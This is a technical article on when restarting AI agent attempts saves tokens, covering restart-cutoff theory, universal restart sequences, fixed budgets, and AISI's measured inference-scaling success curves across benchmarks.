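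$$L(p) + (1-p)\frac{Q(p)}{\mathbb{E}[T]} < p.$$

The left side is the fraction of the original work that remains if no attempt runs past $Q(p)$, and the right side is the fraction of successes that remain. In the 10-or-100 example with independent attempts, stopping at 10 steps keeps 50% of the successes with 18% of the work.

A quick version of the test is to check whether the median runtime is less than half the mean. If it is, restarting at the median helps, because half the attempts succeed by then and the expected total runtime is therefore at most twice the median.

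If some attempts succeed and others never do, the mean runtime is infinite and restarts always help. Many agent tasks are probably like this. The result is less useful than it sounds, because it compares restarts with letting one attempt run forever, which nobody would do. The choice of cutoff still matters, as the token example showed.

The test gives different answers for some common distributions:

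- **Exponential.** The cost $\ell(c)$ equals the mean for every cutoff, so restarts change nothing if they are free and do harm if they have any cost.
- **Weibull.** Restarts help if the shape parameter $k$ is below 1, so that the hazard falls, and hurt if $k$ is above 1. For $k<1$, the calculated best cutoff is zero, with an expected cost of zero.
- **Lognormal.** Some cutoff always helps, but Lorenz found that the gain is marginal when $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the runtime, is below about 0.8.

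The Weibull result is absurd as practical advice because no agent can solve a bug instantly. It arises because the fitted curve has an extremely high hazard near zero, where there are no real successes. Including a minimum solving time $b$ fixes this, and has the same effect on the calculation as adding a set-up time to each attempt. Suppose the runtime follows a Weibull distribution with $k=0.5$ and a mean of 2M tokens, and every attempt must first spend 100,000 tokens reading the code. The best cutoff is then about 211,000 tokens, and the average number of tokens used per solve falls from 2.1M without restarts to 0.67M. If the minimum is 1M tokens, the best cutoff is 2.4M and the average falls only from 3M to 2.4M. Lorenz proves that restarts still help for a falling-hazard Weibull or a lognormal, however long the minimum solving time is. For distributions with an upper limit on runtime,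 a minimum solving time can make restarts useless.

When runtimes are lognormal, a badly chosen cutoff can easily lead to more expected work than never restarting. Restarting at the median raises the expected work by 27% when $\sigma=0.7$, but cuts it to less than a fifth of its no-restart value when $\sigma=2$.

Wolter advises erring on the late side. In one of Wolter's examples, 90% of attempts come from a distribution with a mean of 0.1 and 10% from one with a mean of 1. The best cutoff is about 0.2 and lowers the expected time from 0.19 to 0.127. A cutoff of 0.31 does almost as well, whereas the expected time grows without limit as the cutoff approaches zero. In the token example, the task is never solved with a cutoff below 1M. A late cutoff can also use many more tokens than necessary, as the 20M cutoff does, but the expected number stays finite.

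Early cutoffs also depend on a part of the curve that is hard to estimate. Wörz and Lorenz give the example of a fitted curve that puts the chance of a very short successful run at 0.001 when it is really 0.0001. The fitted and true curves would look identical on an ordinary plot, but restarting at that point would take ten times as long as predicted.

### A test based on the spread of runtimes

Sometimes restarts come at random moments, for example when a server fails. Pal and Reuveni show that adding random restarts at a low constant rate shortens the expected time exactly when the standard deviation of the runtime exceeds its mean, which is to say when the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is greater than 1.

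*The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) derives the condition from a well-known puzzle about waiting times. A random moment is more likely to fall within a long run than a short one, simply because long runs cover more time. If runtimes have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_T$, the average time remaining at a random moment is

$$\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma_T^2}{2\mu}.$$

A fresh run takes $\mu$ on average, so interrupting helps when this expression is greater than $\mu$, which means when $\sigma_T > \mu$.

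A fixed cutoff can still help when the ratio is below 1. In the 10-or-100 example, the mean is 55 and the standard deviation is 45, so random restarts at a low rate would increase the expected time, but a fixed cutoff of 10 cuts it by almost two-thirds. The test doesn't apply directly to attempts that may never succeed, because neither their mean nor their standard deviation is finite.

Comparing the standard deviation with the mean is more useful for checking a restart policy that is already in place. Pal and Reuveni prove that under the best fixed cutoff, the standard deviation of the total time is never greater than its mean. In the token example with a 20M cutoff, the total has a mean of 28.6M and a standard deviation of 29.8M. Since the standard deviation is greater than the mean, a better cutoff exists, but this comparison doesn't identify it.

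### Restarting without knowing the distribution

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also considered a solver that knows nothing about the runtime distribution. They proposed a sequence of cutoffs that works for any distribution:

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, \ldots$$

Each longer version of the sequence consists of two copies of the previous version followed by the next power of two. The first 15 attempts include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length receives eight units of work. Whatever the best cutoff is, some power of two is close to it, and attempts of that length receive a fair share of the total work.

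Dividing the work in this way costs a logarithmic factor, because the number of different lengths grows with the logarithm of the work. If $\ell^*$ is the expected cost of the best fixed cutoff, Luby and colleagues proved that the universal sequence costs at most

$$192\,\ell^*(\log_2 \ell^* + 5).$$

They also proved that no other universal sequence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constant of 192 makes the bound very loose, but Kautz and colleagues warn that the "log factor", including constants, can still amount to two or more orders of magnitude in practice.

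The universal sequence's performance depends heavily on the unit of work. In the token example, it uses about 4.1M tokens per solve if one unit is 1M tokens, only a quarter more than the best cutoff, but 1M happens to be exactly the right length for an attempt. If the unit is 10,000 tokens, no attempt can succeed until the sequence reaches a length of 128 units, after using almost 9M tokens on shorter attempts. The expected total is then about 27M tokens per solve, eight times that of the best cutoff, though still far below the theoretical bound of 8.6 billion.

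The universal sequence can also be slower than never restarting. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) discusses tasks on which every attempt takes the same time. If that time is 128 units, the sequence needs 1,024. The paper describes a later strategy whose expected total time is at most a constant times the geometric mean of a single attempt's runtime, which is never greater than the ordinary mean. If some attempts never succeed, both means are infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

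Doubling the cutoff after each failure is simpler. Wu and van Beek (2007), in *On Universal Restart Strategies for Backtracking Search*, report that cutoffs that grow by a constant factor between 1 and 2 often work well in practice. Ashur and Har-Peled show that such sequences can be arbitrarily worse than the best cutoff. In the token example, half of all long attempts never succeed. With doubling, each further attempt is twice as long and half as likely to be needed, so each adds roughly the same amount to the expected runtime, which is therefore infinite. If the cutoff grows by a factor of 1.5 instead, the expected runtime is finite.

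Several other strategies match Luby's guarantee up to a constant. Ashur and Har-Peled propose drawing each cutoff $t$ at random with probability proportional to $1/t^2$, so about 61% of attempts get one unit and 15% get two. They also suggest pausing attempts that reach their cutoff and resuming them when a longer cutoff comes up, which avoids repeating work. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) sets the length of the $n$th attempt to the largest power of two that divides $n$, so the first eight lengths are 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8.

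### When the budget is limited

So far the aim has been to minimise expected work with no limit on the total. With a fixed retry budget $B$, the aim is usually to maximise the chance of at least one success. Write $B = qc + r$, where $q$ is the number of full attempts that fit and $r$ is the remainder. If the remainder goes to one shorter attempt, Jain and Vedam give the chance of success as

$$P_c(B) = 1 - (1-F(c))^q\,(1-F(r)).$$

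This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, restarting adds no overhead, and failed attempts use their full allowance. In the token example, with a budget of 20M tokens, at least one of twenty 1M-token attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.7^{20} = 99.9\%$, while a single 20M-token attempt succeeds half the time.

The best cutoff may depend on the token budget. Suppose 10% of attempts on a task succeed at 1M tokens, 80% succeed at 10M, and the rest never succeed. With an unlimited budget, cutoffs of 1M and 10M both average about 10M tokens per success. With a budget of 5M, five attempts of 1M each have a 41% chance of at least one success, while a single 5M attempt has a 10% chance. With a budget of 10M, ten attempts of 1M each have a 65% chance, while a single 10M attempt has a 90% chance.

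No cutoff shorter than the budget is best for every task. Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds after 2M tokens. Restarting every 1M tokens would never solve it, even though an uninterrupted attempt always does. A 2M cutoff would solve this task but not one that takes 2.1M. But if attempts either succeed by the cutoff or never do, and at least two fit into the budget, restarting is always better than one long attempt. Jain and Vedam prove both results for every possible cutoff, so justifying restarts requires some knowledge of when attempts on the task succeed.

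The universal sequence has the same problem. Its guarantee is about expected work with no limit, and a small budget may run out before the sequence reaches a useful length. With 30 model calls and a unit of one call, the first 14 attempts use 24 calls, which leaves only six of the eight planned for the next attempt, so no attempt lasts longer than six calls. The five DeepSeek runs that fixed a SymPy bug took 13 to 28 calls, so this schedule would have stopped all of them before they succeeded.

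### One schedule for many tasks

Someone running an agent often has past data on many tasks but doesn't know what kind of task the next one is. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) studies how to choose a single sequence of cutoffs for a whole set of problems. It gives methods for computing a schedule from known distributions, learning one from training problems, and adjusting it as new problems arrive.

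A small example shows how such a schedule differs from a fixed cutoff. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Each attempt on an easy task has a 0.5 probability of solving it at 1M tokens, and otherwise never solves it. Every attempt on a hard task solves it at 10M tokens. All tasks must eventually be solved.

A fixed 1M cutoff would never solve a hard task, even though the formula for $\ell(c)$, applied to the pooled curve with $F(1\text{M}) = 0.25$, gives an average of 4M per solve. A fixed 10M cutoff solves every task, at an average of 10.5M each. The best schedule averages 7.6M per task by making two attempts with a 1M cutoff, then one at 10M, then more at 1M for as long as necessary.

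Each failure now changes the probability that the task is hard, which starts at 50%. It rises to 67% after one failed 1M attempt and to 80% after two, at which point a 10M attempt is worthwhile. If that attempt also fails, the task must be easy, and short attempts are best again. Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz (2002) show how to compute such policies with dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones.

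A learned schedule can also switch between solvers. In *Combining Multiple Heuristics Online* (2007), Streeter and colleagues schedule several search methods whose speeds vary by problem. Schäpermeier (2025) builds a fixed schedule for numerical optimisers from benchmark runs, without first fitting a distribution. An agent schedule could similarly try a cheap model several times before a more expensive one. All these schedules depend on training tasks that resemble the new ones, including in how often each kind of difficult task appears.

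### Watching the attempt

All the rules so far use only the fact that an attempt has not yet succeeded. Jain and Vedam show that this can be too little information to choose well. Suppose an attempt has not succeeded and one model call remains, which could go to this attempt or to a new one. On one kind of task, the current attempt is certain to succeed on its next call, and a new one cannot succeed in a single call. On another kind, attempts succeed on their first call with probability $p$ or never do, so only a new attempt has a chance. The user cannot tell the two kinds apart from the lack of success so far. Any rule, even a random one, will therefore have a chance of success at least $p/(1+p)$ below the best possible on one of the two kinds. With $p=0.5$, that is a loss of at least 33 percentage points.

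Kautz and colleagues based the restart rule on the solver's behavior during a run. They recorded features of each run over its first 1,000 steps, such as the number of variables still without a value and the depth of the search. A decision tree used these features to predict whether the run would be long or short. The restart policy could then use a different cutoff for each predicted type.

Let $d_i$ be the probability that an attempt is of type $i$, $F_i$ the runtime distribution for that type, and $c_i$ its cutoff. The cost per solve is again the average work per attempt divided by the average chance of success:

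$$\ell(c_1,\ldots,c_n) = \frac{\sum_i d_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[\min(T,c_i)]}{\sum_i d_i F_i(c_i)}.$$

The best values of $c_i$ have to be found together, and they generally differ from the cutoffs that would be best if each type occurred alone.

In the token example, suppose a monitor can tell after 200,000 tokens whether an attempt will succeed at 1M tokens, succeed at 20M or never succeed. If only the hopeless attempts are stopped, each solve takes 8.8M tokens on average. Also stopping the attempts that would succeed at 20M lowers the average to 1.5M, because finishing one of them would take another 19.8M tokens, far more than a new solve. Kautz and colleagues derive the general rule that a type of attempt should be dropped after the observation if continuing it, for any length of time, would take more work per extra success than the policy that drops it takes per success.

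Even an imperfect monitor helps. Suppose it lets through 90% of the attempts that would succeed at 1M and 10% of the others, which then run to a 1M cutoff. The total is then about 1.7M per solve, roughly half the 3.3M of the best policy without a monitor. This assumes that running the monitor adds nothing to the total and that new attempts are independent of the ones it stops.

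## What do measured success curves of AI agents look like?

Applying the restart rules requires the runtime distribution of a single task. Evaluators rarely run an agent on the same task more than a few times, so most publish success curves pooled across tasks instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured these pooled curves with unusually large budgets.

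### How AISI built its curves

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested agents with 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as benchmarks usually allow. It ran six models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (specialist questions from many fields). Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

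The team added earlier AISI data from two cyber tests, which brought the number of models to 12. One test is a set of 71 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which an agent finds a hidden string by exploiting a security flaw. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Each model again had five runs per task.

The token caps ranged from 5M on HLE to 50M on the CTF tasks and 100M on The Last Ones. They count both what the model reads and what it writes, so an agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of history on each of 50 calls uses 5M tokens. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced its older parts with a summary written by the model. This context compaction lets a run continue beyond the amount of text a model can process at once. On the five main benchmarks, an agent could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software ended the run if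 three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

For a pass/fail task, let $s_i$ be 1 if run $i$ ever submits a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens it has used when it first does so. The curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if the run succeeded by budget $t$. Here $\kappa_i$ is the runtime $T$. If all $N$ runs are on one task, $S(t)$ is the same estimate of $F(t)$ as in the ten-run example. McFadyen and colleagues average over a whole benchmark, which gives the pooled success curve. HealthBench and The Last Ones award partial credit, so their curves show average scores rather than probabilities of success.

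In the runs without feedback, an agent can submit a correct answer and later replace it with a wrong one, and the curve still counts the run as a success. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept their correct answers. A user without a verifier would therefore often get a lower success rate than the curve shows.

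### Where the curves rise and where they flatten

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each cap with the score at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | AISI's cap | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6 |
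| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small because the cap was only 1.4 times the typical budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's. The 7.3M figure is also generous, since it corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, while the median limit on TerminalBench tasks is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports that going from 1M to 10M tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HLE and FrontierMath, the spread between models is nearly as large as the average gain.

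McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelled off if the last doubling of the token budget added less than 0.3 points, a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10M tokens, and all ten were still improving on the CTF tasks at 50M. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving.

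The test is very sensitive to luck on small benchmarks. With 12 FrontierMath tasks and five runs each, one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 percentage points, which is enough to count the curve as still rising. On SWE-Bench Pro, two late successes in 500 runs are enough.

How the runs ended better shows how much a larger cap could add. In the SWE-Bench Pro runs with feedback, 68.7% ended with a correct answer, 31.0% were stopped because the agent repeated itself, and 0.3% reached the cap. Even if all the capped runs had succeeded, the success rate would have risen only to 69.0%. On TerminalBench, 13.2% reached the cap, so the rate could have risen from 65.8% to as much as 79%. These limits apply when the software stops agents that repeat themselves. Without that rule, or with a prompt that made the agent try something new, some of the runs stopped for repetition might have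 succeeded.

### Submitting again, with and without feedback

Allowing more than one submission raised success on all five main benchmarks, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on HLE. Telling the agent whether each answer was correct made the largest difference on HLE, where later submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

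Most of the benefit came from the first few submissions. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, agents achieved 90% of the total gain within three or four submissions. On HLE, they needed 12 or 13, most of them short answers. On TerminalBench, feedback cut the number needed from 14 to 5.

Someone who can submit many answers to HLE could also succeed by guessing, so McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions. They also compared the grading language model's decisions with those of two stronger models. The grader wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. At that false-acceptance rate, ten independent tries would falsely add at most half a percentage point to the success rate, far less than the gains they observed.

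The runs with feedback represent an agent that can consult a verifier during an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues consider this realistic for code and formal proofs, but less so for open-ended expert questions. The curves from these runs aren't directly comparable with scores from benchmarks that accept a single answer. Later submissions also aren't clean restarts, because the agent keeps its earlier work or a summary of it.

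### What newer models do better

A pooled curve can rise from one model to the next for several reasons, so McFadyen and colleagues also compared results task by task. They defined three measures:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens a successful run on those tasks needs.

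For a single task, reach is whether $F$ rises clearly above zero within the cap, reliability is how high it gets, and efficiency is how early it rises.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excludes The Last Ones because it is a single task. The fitted increase in reach from the oldest to the newest models was 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the CTF tasks and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, most of all on the CTF tasks, where the newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. On the CTF tasks that every model could solve, the newest models needed about 40% as many.

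Efficiency is hard to compare across models because newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. Reliability is also hard to compare because each model's figure covers only the tasks it could solve. The averages also obscure the tasks on which newer models did worse than their predecessors, which AISI puts at roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the test suite.

AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens. Its results show this clearly on the CTF tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where curves rose more steeply for newer models once they had begun to succeed, but there was little sign of it on the other three benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. But it finds that the largest useful budget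 has grown over time, and that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period. The evidence that newer models can use larger budgets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they get more from each token.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had already reported large effects of budget in tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a security company, on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50M tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget increased from 10M to 50M tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of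 the agent software.

The relationship can be written as

$$\bar F(t) \approx a + b\log_{10} t,$$

where $\bar F$ is the pooled success curve. Every doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, about $0.3b$. Going from 10M to 20M tokens therefore adds as much as going from 1M to 2M, but takes ten times as many extra tokens. The line has to bend eventually, since success can't exceed 100%. On two simulated networks, AISI saw the same pattern with no plateau, and gains of up to 59% between 10M and 100M tokens. In the later data from The Last Ones, the newest model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, did level off, after completing most of the steps.

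Differences between tasks can produce a straight line like this, as in Kautz and colleagues' example of runs that take 10 steps or 100. So although each extra token adds less, long runs are not necessarily increasingly stuck. For example, if a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that always take 100,000, 1M, 10M and 100M tokens, the pooled success rate rises by 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget.

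The curve would be the same if all the tasks were alike and each attempt were equally likely to take any of those four amounts. In that case, restarting every 100,000 tokens would cut the average per solve from almost 28M tokens to 400,000. If each task instead took a fixed number of tokens, an agent restarted that often would never solve the longer ones.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that agents are closer to the first case. In two agent evaluations, the log of the number of tokens to success varied little between runs on the same task. The pooled curve is smooth because it combines many steeper curves for individual tasks, which rise at different budgets. If successful runtimes on a task are that similar, there are few unusually quick runs for an early restart to exploit. A later restart could still help by replacing runs that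 have already failed or have passed the point where the task is usually solved.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) shows how steep such a curve can be. When agents building circuit simulations were capped at 115,000 output tokens per run, only one of 48 runs (2%) succeeded, because the agent used up its budget before writing anything. Doubling the cap to 230,000 raised the success rate to 52% (32 of 62 runs). Restarting at the lower cap would not have been a good substitute for the larger budget, however many restarts were allowed.

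Success curves plotted against human task time also can't separate how the hazard changes within a task from how tasks differ, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out. Several analysts had fitted falling failure hazards to time-horizon data, but a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards would look the same.

### Tokens and human time

If each task has its own typical budget, it would be useful to predict that budget before running an agent. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve the same task. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks. In both sets, the relationship was approximately a power law,

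$$\text{tokens} \propto h^{\beta},$$

where $h$ is human time and $\beta$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI notes that individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. This growth is steeper than most of the fitted range of exponents implies. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even with $\beta=1$, a one-minute task would have to take more than 400,000 tokens for a week-long task to take a billion. The fitted exponent is the safer guide to how the token requirement grows with task length.

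Using the successful run with the fewest tokens can distort the relationship in two ways. Easy tasks have more successful runs to choose from, so their minimum is likely to be lower, which makes the relationship look steeper. Tasks that need more tokens than the cap are left out, which makes it look flatter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) avoids the first problem by measuring tokens per correct answer on mathematical programming puzzles. The paper's hypothesis was an exponent above 1, but most of the fitted exponents were below 1. The fits cover only the puzzles that each model solved fairly reliably.

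A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens the measured time horizon. AISI estimated the task length, measured in human completion time, at which models succeed 80% of the time on its CTF tasks. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5M to 50M tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

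The horizon grew only sevenfold when the token budget grew 20-fold. If tokens had been the only limit, the horizon would have grown at least 20-fold, given an exponent of 1 or less, so many attempts at longer tasks must have failed for other reasons. AISI still uses the 2.5M-token cap for its standard horizon estimates because, without it, success rates on its present tasks are too high to calculate a horizon.

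### The newest curves

The newest model in the June 2026 study dates from April, and later models are much stronger. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Budgets have also grown. The research group Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch.

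*OpenRUA* (2026) gives success curves for several recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks in which a coding agent controls a robot. It records the first step at which the robot achieves the goal and plots success against both turns and output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.0% of episodes, Opus 5 in 72.5% and Fable 5.1 in 75.0%. Their median turn counts were 301, 103 and 73, so Fable 5.1 typically needed fewer turns than Opus 5 for almost the same final score. The choice of unit also matters here, because with more reasoning effort GPT-6 Astra wrote more tokens per turn, yet its average episode became cheaper.

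The harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, can also change the success curve. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks with three harnesses. With no common budget, the success rates were between 82.7% and 82.9%. When a success counted only if the run used at most about 7,900 output tokens, the rates were 53.5% with Claude Code, 49.2% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. The limit applies to a run's total output, so an agent that already has a working solution can still exceed it by checking that solution.

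### Reading a smaller budget off a longer run

All these curves except the power-electronics comparison use long runs to estimate success at smaller budgets. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) points out that this works only if an agent's actions don't depend on the budget it expects. An agent that knows it has 1M tokens might submit a rough answer early, while one with 50M might investigate first. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

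The power-electronics experiments tested this on a small scale. When the instructions gave a limit of 115,000 tokens but the software allowed 230,000, all four runs succeeded. Showing the agent its remaining tokens after each tool call didn't significantly change success, with 12 of 16 runs succeeding in one condition and 14 of 24 in the other. At least for these tasks, the enforced limit mattered more than the announced one. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect, and other agents may plan their budgets more carefully.

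### What five runs can show

Five runs per task are enough for a pooled curve over 100 tasks but give little information about any one task. AISI counted a CTF task as within reach only if the agent succeeded at least twice in five runs. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of meeting that requirement, so the task would usually look out of reach, even though the agent would probably solve it at least once in 30 attempts.

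Extra runs can be informative even when they are short. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each stopped at 1M tokens, could distinguish successive generations of AI models, whereas the full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50M tokens per run. They also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, so short runs can't fully replace long ones.

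Most published scores can't be placed on a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study and found that 42 did not report a token budget, 47 did not report a time limit, and 28 did not state how many answers an agent could submit per run.

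## Can heavy-tail tests tell whether agents get stuck?

When deciding whether to restart, an attempt counts as stuck if a fresh attempt at the same task would probably succeed sooner. In backtracking search, heavy tails were good evidence of this because Gomes and colleagues ran a solver thousands of times on a single problem and let runs continue for up to a million backtracks. Agent data rarely meet either condition, because token caps cut off the tail and most published curves combine many tasks. On such data, heavy-tail tests can give the same result whether attempts get stuck or some tasks are harder than others. Repeated runs on the same task can distinguish the two.

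### What each test needs

A power-law tail appears as a straight line on a log-log survival plot, but showing one convincingly takes many runs and a wide range of runtimes. With 100 runs, the lowest probability above zero that the plot can show is 1%. Caps on agents' iterations also limit the range of runtimes. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports caps for two coding agents, 40 iterations for RepairAgent and 100 for OpenHands. If the quickest successes take five iterations, RepairAgent's runtimes can differ by at most a factor of eight. Over such a narrow range, a power law, a lognormal and a Weibull can look much alike.

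The Hill estimator turns the slope of the line into a number. The analyst chooses a threshold $u$ and uses only the runs that last longer. If $x_i$ is the work recorded for run $i$, and $d$ of these runs succeed before the cap, a version that allows for the cap is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{d}{\sum_{x_i>u}\ln(x_i/u)}.$$

It is worth trying several thresholds, because the estimate stays roughly the same for a power law as the threshold rises but increases for an exponential distribution. For an exponential with a mean of 1M tokens, it increases from about 1.7 at a threshold of 1M to 5.9 at 5M.

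Attempts that never succeed distort this test. Suppose half of all attempts have exponential runtimes with a mean of 1M tokens, and the other half run without success until a cap of 50M. With a threshold of 1M, the estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.09, lower than any value Gomes and colleagues found for solvers. With a cap of 500M it would be 0.06. These estimates are low even though the runtimes don't follow a power law. The unsuccessful attempts flatten the survival curve, so the estimate mainly depends on their share and the cap.

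The Kaplan–Meier estimator has a related problem. As the ten-run example showed, it overstates success if runs that end themselves count as censored. The remedy is to count solving and giving up as competing events, since a run that ends in one way can no longer end in the other. If $h(u)$ is the chance that a run still going solves the task in block $u$, and $G(u)$ is the share of runs still going when that block starts, then

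$$F(t) = \sum_{u \le t} G(u)\,h(u).$$

In the ten-run example, the shares of runs still going at the start of the three blocks were 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and those runs' chances of solving the bug within the block were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.33. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives $0.4+0.1+0.1=0.6$, the actual share of runs that solved the bug.

This method assumes that the cap is unrelated to how a run is going, which is true of a limit fixed in advance. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore treats runs stopped at a preset step limit as censored, but not runs that fail because the software can't parse the agent's output. It excludes those failures from its scoring, but an estimate of $F$ has to count them as failures. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve works when a run can end in only one way before the limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn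 Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for the number of steps before an agent makes a claim that ends the episode, with a limit of 20 steps.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, applied competing-events analysis to language models answering competition mathematics questions. They collected ten responses from each of ten model set-ups on 2,787 questions, with each response capped at 4,096 tokens. On one question, the same model answered correctly after 1,478 tokens on one try, answered incorrectly after 3,032 on another, and ran out of tokens on a third. In all ten set-ups, the chance that an unfinished response would soon end correctly rose at first and then fell.

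That fall could mean the model gets stuck, but it could also reflect differences in difficulty between questions. The longer a response runs without an answer, the more likely the question is one the model finds hard. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for features of each question's text, but those features can't capture all of its difficulty. Their own predictions of pass@k needed a further adjustment for differences between questions that the features had missed.

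### Late and never look the same below a cap

Suppose half of all attempts on a task succeed at exactly 10M tokens, which is also the cap. If allowed to continue, the other half might succeed at 11M, have success times that follow a power law, or never succeed. The recorded data would be the same in all three cases, but the best restart policy would differ. If the rest succeed at 11M, restarting at 10M uses an average of 20M tokens per solve, compared with 10.5M for letting attempts finish. If the rest never succeed, restarting at 10M is best.

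A cap on tokens per run doesn't affect comparisons between cutoffs below it, because the expected total runtime $\ell(c)$ depends only on the runtime distribution up to $c$. Someone with enough runs on one task can therefore choose among those cutoffs without knowing whether the tail is heavy. The tail matters when deciding whether to allow more tokens than the cap.

The problem may grow as models improve. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, weaker set-ups failed mostly by giving wrong answers, while stronger set-ups more often ran out of tokens. Unlike a wrong answer, a response stopped at the token cap might have succeeded if it had continued. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes a method that predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need, but even this direct prediction about the tail may be impossible to check if the run stops before reaching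 the bound.

### Two populations with the same curve

Mixed tasks would still be a problem without the cap. Population A is the token example used earlier to calculate cutoffs. Its tasks are all alike, and each attempt has a 30% chance of solving the task at 1M tokens, a 20% chance of solving it at 20M, and a 50% chance of never solving it. In population B, the tasks differ. The agent always solves the same 30% of them at 1M tokens and another 20% at 20M, and it never solves the remaining half.

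| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled success by 1M tokens | 30% | 30% |
| Pooled success by 20M tokens | 50% | 50% |
| Success with one run of 20M | 50% | 50% |
| Success with twenty runs of 1M | 99.9% | 30% |
| Two 20M runs on a task both succeed | 25% | 50% |
| Two 20M runs on a task disagree | 50% | 0% |

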